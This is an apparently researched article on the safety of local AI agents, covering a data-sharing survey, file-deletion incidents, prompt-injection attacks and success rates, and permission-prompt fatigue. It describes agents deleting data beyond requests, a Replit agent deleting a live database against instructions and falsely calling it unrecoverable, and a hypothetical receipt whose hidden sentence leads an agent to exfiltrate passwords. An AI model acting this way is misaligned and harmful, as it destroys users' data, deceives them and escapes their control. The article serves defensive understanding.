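The cloud drive is the closest thing in the study to a folder on a laptop. In the travel questions, where it held documents such as passport scans and visa records, participants agreed to share 74% of the time but gave standing permission only 18% of the time. Most were willing to open the drive for a stated purpose but wanted to decide again next time. A yes-or-no survey question would not capture this preference, which is different from refusal.

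Participants also distinguished between kinds of data. They withheld a child's name in 65% of the cases where the task needed it, passport information in 54% and a social security number in 46%. They had little trouble with meeting details. They readily shared vague items that sounded harmless, such as the name of a Slack workspace, which they shared unnecessarily in 89% of instances, possibly because they couldn't tell what it was for.

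Participants were much less likely to share an unnecessary item when they recognized that the task didn't need it. They shared about 38% of the items they correctly judged unnecessary, compared with about 78% of the unnecessary items they believed the task needed. No participant made the appropriate choice on every item, and only 19% did so on at least 90% of items. Over-sharing was much more common than withholding something useful. However, the researchers decided which items were necessary, and a participant might reasonably have disagreed.

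People probably became stricter when they saw the assistant make the mistake of asking for data it didn't need. The proportion who never answered "always share" was 17% when all the requested data was necessary and 26% when some of it wasn't. Part of that difference may be because there were only five questions of the second kind, which gave people fewer chances to say "always". But the proportion who never answered "never share" fell from 32% to 21%, although having fewer questions should have raised it.

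Older participants gave fewer standing permissions ("always share"), and people who knew more about AI and used it more gave more. Men and women hardly differed. Participants who named an area as a concern gave fewer standing permissions for travel data, but not for financial data. Those who named travel chose "always share" for 20% of travel data, compared with 36% across all participants. Those who named finance chose it for 22.4% of financial data, compared with 22.2% across all participants.

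Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the decisions, so that software could answer routine requests on the user's behalf. They combined two methods. In the first, a language model received a description of the participant (age group, education, gender, use of AI, attitude to privacy) and their earlier decisions. The second looked for other participants with similar answers, as a film recommendation service does. The researchers withheld the answers to a fifth of the questions at a time, and the combined system predicted them from the rest.

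The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When the researchers kept only the most confident ones, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those covered just 25.9% of requests, and the user had to answer the rest.

The test included only "always" and "never" answers, 7,563 of them from 181 people. Since 5,244 of these were "always", a program that approved everything would have scored 69%, compared with the system's 85.1%. Without any earlier decisions from the participant, the system scored only 66.9%, although unlike that program it would have refused most of what people wanted refused. One to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it approved about 15% of the items that the participant had said never to share, which is a high error rate for someone who is cautious about passports and tax records.

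Leaving out the "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of the total, also made the problem easier, since those are presumably where people were least sure. Accuracy also varied a lot between people. The system predicted every decision correctly for 13% of participants, but averaged only 70% for the fifth of participants it predicted worst. It did no better than chance for one participant, who shared freely on some subjects and refused on others. Decisions about payment details were among the hardest to predict, with 59% accuracy.

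The study tells us more about privacy than about the other worries. All of the scenarios were hypothetical, nobody's real passport was at stake, and no request involved deleting a file or running a command. A participant could picture why a travel site might want a date of birth. Judging whether a command will delete only what it should is a different skill, and someone who answers the first kind of question sensibly may still get the second kind wrong. (How people respond to real permission prompts is the subject of a later section.)

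### When the agent breaks something by itself

An agent can destroy a user's files even when no attacker is involved. These accidents take two forms that can look identical to the user.

A model acting on a user's computer can go wrong in two ways. It can be wrong about what a command will affect, as when it means to empty a temporary folder and empties the wrong one. It can also run a command that does just what it intended but that the user never asked for, as when an agent totals the receipts, writes the total in a spreadsheet and then deletes the originals to tidy up. A fair test is whether the user would have been content if the command had worked exactly as the model described it. If so, the agent made a mistake, and if not, it went beyond the request.

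Checking the result of each step catches many mistakes, but it doesn't help when an agent carries out the wrong plan without error. That problem requires clearer instructions or, better, a limit that the harness or the operating system enforces.

A mistake can be very small. Suppose the traveller asks the agent to put the receipts into a new folder called `trip`. On a Mac or a Linux machine the model might ask for these commands, one at a time:

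```
mkdir trip
mv receipt-1.txt trip
mv receipt-2.txt trip
mv receipt-3.txt trip
```

The first command makes the folder and the others move the files into it. If the first command fails and the model overlooks the error, there is no folder called `trip` to move the files into. The `mv` command also renames files, so it renames the first receipt to `trip`. The next two commands do the same with the second and third receipts, each silently replacing the receipt before it, so the only file left contains the third receipt. All three `mv` commands return exit code 0, so the harness reports three successes. Writing `trip/` with a slash at the end would have prevented this, because `mv` would then have stopped with an error.

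Something similar happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. According to his published account, he asked it to move the contents of a folder of programming experiments into a new folder. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked and issued the move commands. Gupta concluded that each move had renamed a file to the missing folder's name, overwriting the file moved before it. He worked this out afterwards, so the exact mechanism is less certain than the loss. His main criticism was that the agent did not check whether the folder existed before relying on it, which would have taken one more tool call.

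A worse case involved Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent, released in November 2025. Within weeks, a photographer and designer in Greece, who gave his name as Tassos M., reported on Reddit that it had wiped an entire drive. He was building a small program to sort his pictures and had asked for help with a problem that involved clearing the project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent issued a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it, apparently targeting the top level of the D: drive instead of the project folder. Files deleted this way don't go to the Recycle Bin, and recovery software didn't help much, but he had most of the data on another drive.

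Tassos had been using Antigravity's Turbo mode, a bypass mode in which the agent acts without permission prompts. Google told the technology news site The Register that it took such issues seriously and was investigating the report. Tassos accepted some of the blame for trusting the tool but argued that a company that lets its software issue an irreversible command is also responsible, and the question of who is responsible for the damage went little further.

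By the test above, both of these were mistakes. Gupta did want his files moved and Tassos did want a cache cleared.

A case from February 2026 is harder to classify. Nick Davidov, an investor, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork requested permission to delete some temporary files, and he agreed. He then found that it had also deleted a folder with some fifteen years of family photographs. His account, which he posted on X, doesn't settle whether the model misidentified the photographs as temporary files or identified them correctly and deleted them as part of the tidying, which would have gone beyond what he had approved. He got the photographs back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for a limited time. When Anthropic launched Cowork a month earlier, it had warned users that Claude could delete local files if instructed to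 and might misinterpret instructions. Such a warning is honest, but it leaves users to work out which instructions are risky.

The best example of an agent clearly going beyond its instructions involves an online database, not local files. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service where an agent writes and runs programs on the company's machines. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried and was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate live databases from development databases, so that an instruction would no longer be their only protection.

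Lemkin's experience is also a reason to be careful with the apologies that made several of these stories famous. Gemini CLI wrote that it had been grossly incompetent, and Antigravity's agent wrote that it was horrified. News reports quoted these apologies as explanations, but an apology is no more reliable than a model's other claims about its own work. The harness's log is much better evidence. In the Antigravity case, part of what the public knows about the faulty command comes from the agent's own description.

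### Nobody counts the sessions that went well

These cases show that a widely used agent can destroy files without any attacker, and they show some of the ways it happens. Estimating how likely it is would require knowing how many sessions ended in a loss and how many sessions there were in total. Some losses are known because victims posted about them. Vendors may know the total number of sessions, but they can't easily tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one.

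The number of public posts about losses doesn't show how likely a loss is, because it also depends on how many victims write about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run a million agent sessions a day on their own computers and that one session in 100,000 destroys something the user wanted to keep. If every victim wrote about it, there would be 3,650 alarming posts a year. There would be just as many if one session in 1,000 ended in a loss but only one victim in 100 wrote about it, while most restored a backup or accepted the loss. Someone who runs 1,000 sessions a year would have about a 1% chance of a loss in the first case and a 63% chance in the second.

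The cases that become known are also unusual. A story about a wiped drive and the model's profuse apology spreads further than one about a spreadsheet that lost a column, although the lost column may be the more common accident and the spreadsheet's owner may not have noticed it yet. It is hard for outsiders to exclude cases in which the user misremembered an instruction or had already deleted the file. There is also no good figure for how often people wipe their own files by hand, which would be the natural comparison.

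Personal experience is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If someone has run 200 sessions without losing anything, and each session carried the same independent risk *p* of a loss, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, or one loss in 67 sessions. Higher rates are unlikely given that record, but the user can't tell from it whether the rate is one in 100 or one in a million. A user who feels safe after a few good months may well be right, but hasn't run enough sessions to know.

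## Can a stranger's text turn a model's tools against its user?

The losses described so far happened without an attacker. But anyone who writes a web page, email or downloaded file that an agent opens can hide instructions in it. This is called prompt injection if the model then follows them as if the user had given them.

Security researchers often call this indirect prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker in a direct attack is the person typing, while in an indirect attack it is whoever supplied the page or file. People who run an agent on their own laptop have little reason to attack it, so they need to worry mainly about indirect attacks. These also succeeded more often in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.77% compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection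 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### Why a model can't be sure whose words it is reading

The model receives the user's question, the tool definitions and the tool results as one long sequence of text fragments, which also includes the markers that show where each part begins. It processes a sentence from a receipt with the same weights as a sentence from the user. Vendors train models to follow the user and to treat tool results as information, so a model is unlikely to obey an instruction in a receipt. But no separate mechanism checks where an instruction came from, so wording that the training didn't prepare the model for may still work.

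Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and that they will also follow such instructions from sources other than the user.

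### A receipt with one extra sentence

Suppose the second of the three train receipts came from a booking site that an attacker has tampered with. Below the fare and seat number, the receipt includes a sentence addressed to any AI assistant that opens the file.

The traveller asks for the total, as before, and the extra sentence reaches the model with the rest of the receipt. A current model will usually ignore it, and may warn the user. If the model follows it instead, the next output is a tool call in the same format as any other. The model might use `run_command` to look for a file of saved passwords, and again to send its contents to a web address. If nothing in the harness stops these commands, both run with the traveller's own rights. The model then adds up the receipts and reports the correct total, 260.25 euros.

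A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that nothing else happened. The harness's log would show the extra calls, but few people read a long log after getting the answer they wanted.

Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on real products. In mid-2025, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot let an email make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user, as Chhabra and colleagues recount. Later that year, the security company PromptArmor showed that a doctored web page could lead Google's Antigravity to collect credentials and code from a workspace and send them to a malicious site, as described in Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Willison's 2025 essay also lists fourteen earlier reports, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking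 the route the data took out. The model could still follow the malicious instruction, but the attacker no longer received any data.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison concludes from these cases that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it. The traveller's agent has all three, since it can open the user's files, reads receipts written by other people, and can reach the internet through its command line.

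The combination is easy to create by accident. GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting service, had all three elements by itself. It could read public bug reports (which anyone can file), open the user's private projects, and publish proposed changes where others could see them. When a user runs several servers, each vendor may have secured its own tool, but only the user knows which tools run together.

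The rule works well for theft, because a thief needs every element. It works less well for other harms, as this table shows.

| Harm | No private data | No strangers' text | No way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private files reach the attacker | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The agent deletes or alters files in the workspace | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
| The agent gives a false total or leaves out something important | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
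| The agent cancels a booking through a logged-in account | Prevented, if logins count as private data | Prevented | Prevented, if the block covers the railway's website |

An agent with no internet access can still wipe the folder it is working in, or alter a file that the user later runs or sends to someone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from its summary. No data leaves the user's account, but the user may miss the deadline.

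Removing strangers' text would prevent every harm in the table, but that text is the hardest element to remove. Most people's folders are full of files written by others, such as invoices, attachments and downloaded manuals, and a programmer's project usually includes strangers' code. Cutting off the network is easier to enforce, and a later section explains how sandboxes do it.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, argue that a single sandbox can't separate the three elements of the trifecta, because one legitimate step often needs them all. For example, an agent that books a train around the user's appointments has to read a private calendar, read web pages and send details to a railway. They propose splitting such a job into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that text. Wang works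 for the company behind Sandlock, the tool that enforces these limits, but the argument doesn't depend on that tool.

The split works only if little information passes between the stages. If a stage without network access reads the receipts and passes on only three numbers, a hidden instruction has almost no way to get through, although one of the numbers could still be false. A written summary may include the instruction.

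### How often attacks succeed

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one of the few tests that compare complete agents from competing companies. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario ten times, using the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

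The table adds approximate counts, which follow from the percentages.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic reviewer on | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Newest Claude models in Claude Code, bypass mode (average) | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Same Claude models, automatic reviewer on | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |

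The Claude models were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the count of 2,160 assumes that the average covers all three. The automatic reviewer stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded against Sol, but the choice of model mattered more, since Claude without a reviewer did far better than Sol with one.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it in an article promoting its own reviewer. The article discloses several limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards built into the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the article appeared, and the test didn't cover it. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among those reported. This could have hurt the Claude models' results if the attacks suited them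 better than other models, or helped if Anthropic had trained its newer models to fix the old one's weaknesses.

Other evidence also puts Claude ahead of Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a single attack from this benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. Outsiders helped build the benchmark, but Anthropic reported the scores.

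GPT-6 Astra has overtaken Sol as OpenAI's best model. In OpenAI's own automated test, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may do less well against other kinds of attack.

Independent studies have found higher rates, though mostly under harder conditions or with weaker models:

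- Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, and some of the researchers work for those companies.
- *LivePI* (2026) tested five models in a working agent on a virtual machine and found overall success rates between 10.7% and 29.6%. Instructions planted in group chats succeeded against all five, which suggests that part of the weakness lay in how the agent's software handled chats.
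- *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when no defences were in place. The average includes some old and small models, such as GPT-4o-mini.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted toward the headline rate only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid the attack and met any other conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. But the attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which a stranger planting instructions on a web page can't do.

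The zeros in Anthropic's test also don't mean that its reviewer stops every attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a prompt injection that made both Claude Code and Codex run unauthorised code. The affected models included Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three with a perfect record in the Trajectory Labs test.

### Fifty hostile encounters

A rate of 5.83% may sound tolerable, but an agent that reads a lot of material gets many chances to fail. If each hostile text succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 encounters at the rates Trajectory Labs measured, this gives

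1 − (1 − 0.0583)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

1 − (1 − 0.0009)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.04

The chance of at least one successful attack would be about 95% for a user of Sol with the automatic reviewer and about 4% for a user of the newest Claude models without added safeguards.

The perfect scores don't show that the risk is zero, just as a user's 200 sessions without a loss don't. If the 720 attempts were independent, attacks with a true success rate of about 0.4% would still all fail one time in twenty. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 encounters is nearly one in five. The test was less informative than 720 independent attempts because Trajectory Labs repeated each scenario ten times. If only the 72 scenarios are counted, the same calculation can't rule out a rate of about 4%.

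Repeated attempts are not independent. If they were, at a success rate of 3.1% per attempt, at least one of 15 attacks on Sol would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. A hundred independent attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time.

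The reason is that successful attacks cluster. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Overall, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all the successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in thirteen worked. A user whose work never resembles that scenario may be much safer than the average suggests, while one who does that kind of work every day is less safe. The 95% figure is therefore probably too high for many users.

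Attackers can also reuse a pattern that works. Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Someone who plants text on a public page would presumably start with a pattern like that, and one page can reach every agent that opens it.

The number 50 is only an illustration, because there is no good count of how many hostile texts an ordinary person's agent encounters. An agent that works only on its owner's notes might encounter none in a year, while one that answers public bug reports all day might encounter 50 fairly soon.

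### When the tool itself is the problem

A user can also install a harmful tool. A local MCP server, like any add-on that contains code, has the user's rights. Once the harness starts a malicious server, the server can open files by itself, with no tool call for the harness to check. It could also mislead the model, because it supplies the tool descriptions that the model relies on.

A tool made in good faith can still be dangerous if it has a bug. Anthropic publishes an MCP server that gives an agent access to files in folders the user has chosen. A few lines of the server's own code enforced that limit. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in how the server checked folder names, which allowed access outside the chosen folders. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had found the same flaw independently, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*.

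Several coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, because a downloaded project can contain settings that list MCP servers for the agent to start. But Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start those servers, without a sandbox, as soon as the user accepts. An earlier version of Claude Code warned about the servers and let the user decline them, but Adversa AI found that the warning was missing from version 2.1 onwards. Adversa AI sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits from alarming findings. Still, a user who is asked only whether to trust a folder learns little about which programs are about to start.

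Anthropic also scans the text that tools return for signs of injected instructions. This can catch instructions hidden in a web page that a legitimate tool has fetched, but not a malicious server that copies files in the background, because the copying doesn't appear in the returned text.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules, and doesn't prove that injection is unavoidable. The reader accepted that models that read everything as one stream may always be open to some confusion, but thought that other designs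 might avoid it. That correction seems fair, because the evidence supports a claim about today's models better than a claim about every possible model.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, in any of 129 browser scenarios. But a defence can stop every attack in a test and still miss one that nobody has written yet. Chhabra and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past eight earlier defences against indirect injection about half the time. Willison distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

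Vendors combine defences. Anthropic trains the model to resist hidden instructions, scans tool results before the model acts on them, and in auto mode has a classifier review the model's actions. An attack has to get past all of these to do damage. If a model followed one hidden instruction in 100 and a filter missed one in ten, only one attack in 1,000 would get through, provided the two failed independently.

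Anthropic's figures suggest that the benefit of scanning tool results varies a good deal between models. In its test of coding tasks, scanning cut attackers' success rate from 0.56% to 0.18% against Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% against Mythos 5. The attacks that worked on Mythos 5 were apparently also hard for the scanner to recognise, so multiplying the model's error rate by the scanner's would have greatly underestimated how often attacks succeed.

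Other defences work without recognising an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's mixture of methods, which includes marking untrusted input, running detection tools and using FIDES, a system based on information-flow control. In information-flow control, ordinary software tracks where data came from and refuses certain actions when untrusted data could have influenced them. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences outside the model, because some attacks worked across models from many companies.

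Such a rule could stop the traveller's agent from sending anything out after it has read a receipt. The saved passwords would then stay on the laptop, whatever instructions the extra sentence contained. But the agent could still delete the receipts, and it could no longer email the total to the traveller's employer.

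## Does approving each action keep the user safe?

The traveller could try to prevent both the theft and the deletion by checking every action before it runs. Most local agents offer this, and until August 2026 Claude Code worked this way by default. But it gives limited protection, because people approve nearly everything. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

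### What one approval covers

Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also describes a mode that lets the agent edit, move and delete files inside the workspace without asking. Deny rules apply in every mode, even bypass mode.

A one-time approval covers a single command. Many prompts also offer a lasting approval, labeled, for example, "always allow" or "don't ask again". If the user chooses it, the harness runs matching commands without asking.

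How much a lasting approval permits depends on which commands match it. A rule for `git status`, which lists the changed files in a programming project, permits very little. A rule for every Python command permits almost anything because it matches only the start of the command, and `python3` can start a script that adds three fares or one that empties the home folder. If the traveller chooses "always allow" after seeing only `print(84.50 + 129.00 + 46.75)`, they approve every Python script the agent writes afterwards.

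Deny rules don't close this gap. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, another set of slides from the course mentioned earlier, includes the instructor's settings, which allow every shell command but deny about twenty notorious ones. The slides warn students not to copy these settings, because a deny rule blocks only commands that match its pattern, and a script can delete files without matching the pattern. The instructor relies on keeping copies elsewhere and reviewing the changes.

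Broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% have a broad rule for Python or a similar program, which it considers nearly equivalent. It's unclear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Even if they cover only those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of all active users had let the agent run almost anything.

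A user who reads every prompt may still not learn much from it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. That command may also leave out the important part. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Of the 290 reports of damage in that study, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

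### Does a 97% approval rate mean people aren't looking?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, where there is hardly anything to approve.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Suppose users should refuse one prompt in 1,000. A perfect judge would then approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do. Real users also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when the model takes a clumsy approach. Someone who read every command and refused 3% of them would have the same approval rate as someone who refused 3% at random, but the second person would stop only 3% of the dangerous ones.

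Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic contrasts with the 97% and takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may, but rejecting a plan means something different from refusing an action. In Claude Code, the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so a person who only wants a different folder name will press it. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they are good at spotting dangerous ones.

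Asking people what they do gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 users. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code.

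Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said that whether they let an agent act depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The researchers advise software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because a user who keeps approving the same action may just be tired of being asked.

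Permission prompts in other software have the same problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research on phone permissions, consent dialogs and browser warnings. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to the permission screen when installing an app, and few understood it. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, which means responding less to something as it recurs. Design matters too, and Akhawe and Felt showed in 2013 that some browser warnings work much better than others.

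### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested permission prompts against its automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in auto mode. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the automatic reviewer on the same commands.

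The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how many commands both stopped, only the testers stopped, only the reviewer stopped, and neither stopped.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
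| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person checking the commands that the reviewer let through would have stopped very few more. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, but they should have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

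The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked through prompts faster from the start.

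### How far the result carries over to a real laptop

The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the project, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a paid test wouldn't let them do any damage. People would probably check a command more carefully on a laptop that held fifteen years of family photographs. But people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being observed, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

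The dangers were also obvious. People would presumably miss even more of the subtle ones, such as a script that searches one folder too many, but the reviewer might too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to find the reviewer's weak points. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% is lower than the 11% it missed among the "clearly dangerous" commands in the tester study, so these percentages evidently depend a good deal on who picked the commands.

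Anthropic's comparison measures only the share of harmful commands blocked, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands its reviewer blocked. It does report that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and offers this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without getting in the way, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

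Anthropic also makes the reviewer and paid for the study, which appeared in the same article as the Trajectory Labs test. Willison readily believes that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

Even allowing for all that, a large gap probably remains. If people on their own machines refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the reviewer's rate.

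Anthropic's second comparison, from real use, is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It used a model to grade each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

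Those rates cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, not ordinary ones. The ratio between them could also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten in every 10,000 sessions end in serious harm in either mode, and that the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 150 harmless sessions with manual approval and 410 harmless ones in auto mode, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. A programmer might well have switched to manual approval because they were about to change a live database.

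### Better results from clearer prompts

Two independent experiments found that people can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were part of the job, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond it.

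People who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. That group blocked 53.9%, so there is no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to ten made people more careful. (The model could not block anything by itself, so this was not a test of a reviewer like Anthropic's.)

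A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the other one.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, written in plain language that named the recipient or the amount of money, and more than a third were for something nobody had asked for. Going beyond a request is also not always harmful. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% approved a public post saying the user was away.

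Hossain and colleagues varied the approval prompt. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives no sign of a problem.

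| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from the log to the arranged version, could be due to chance.

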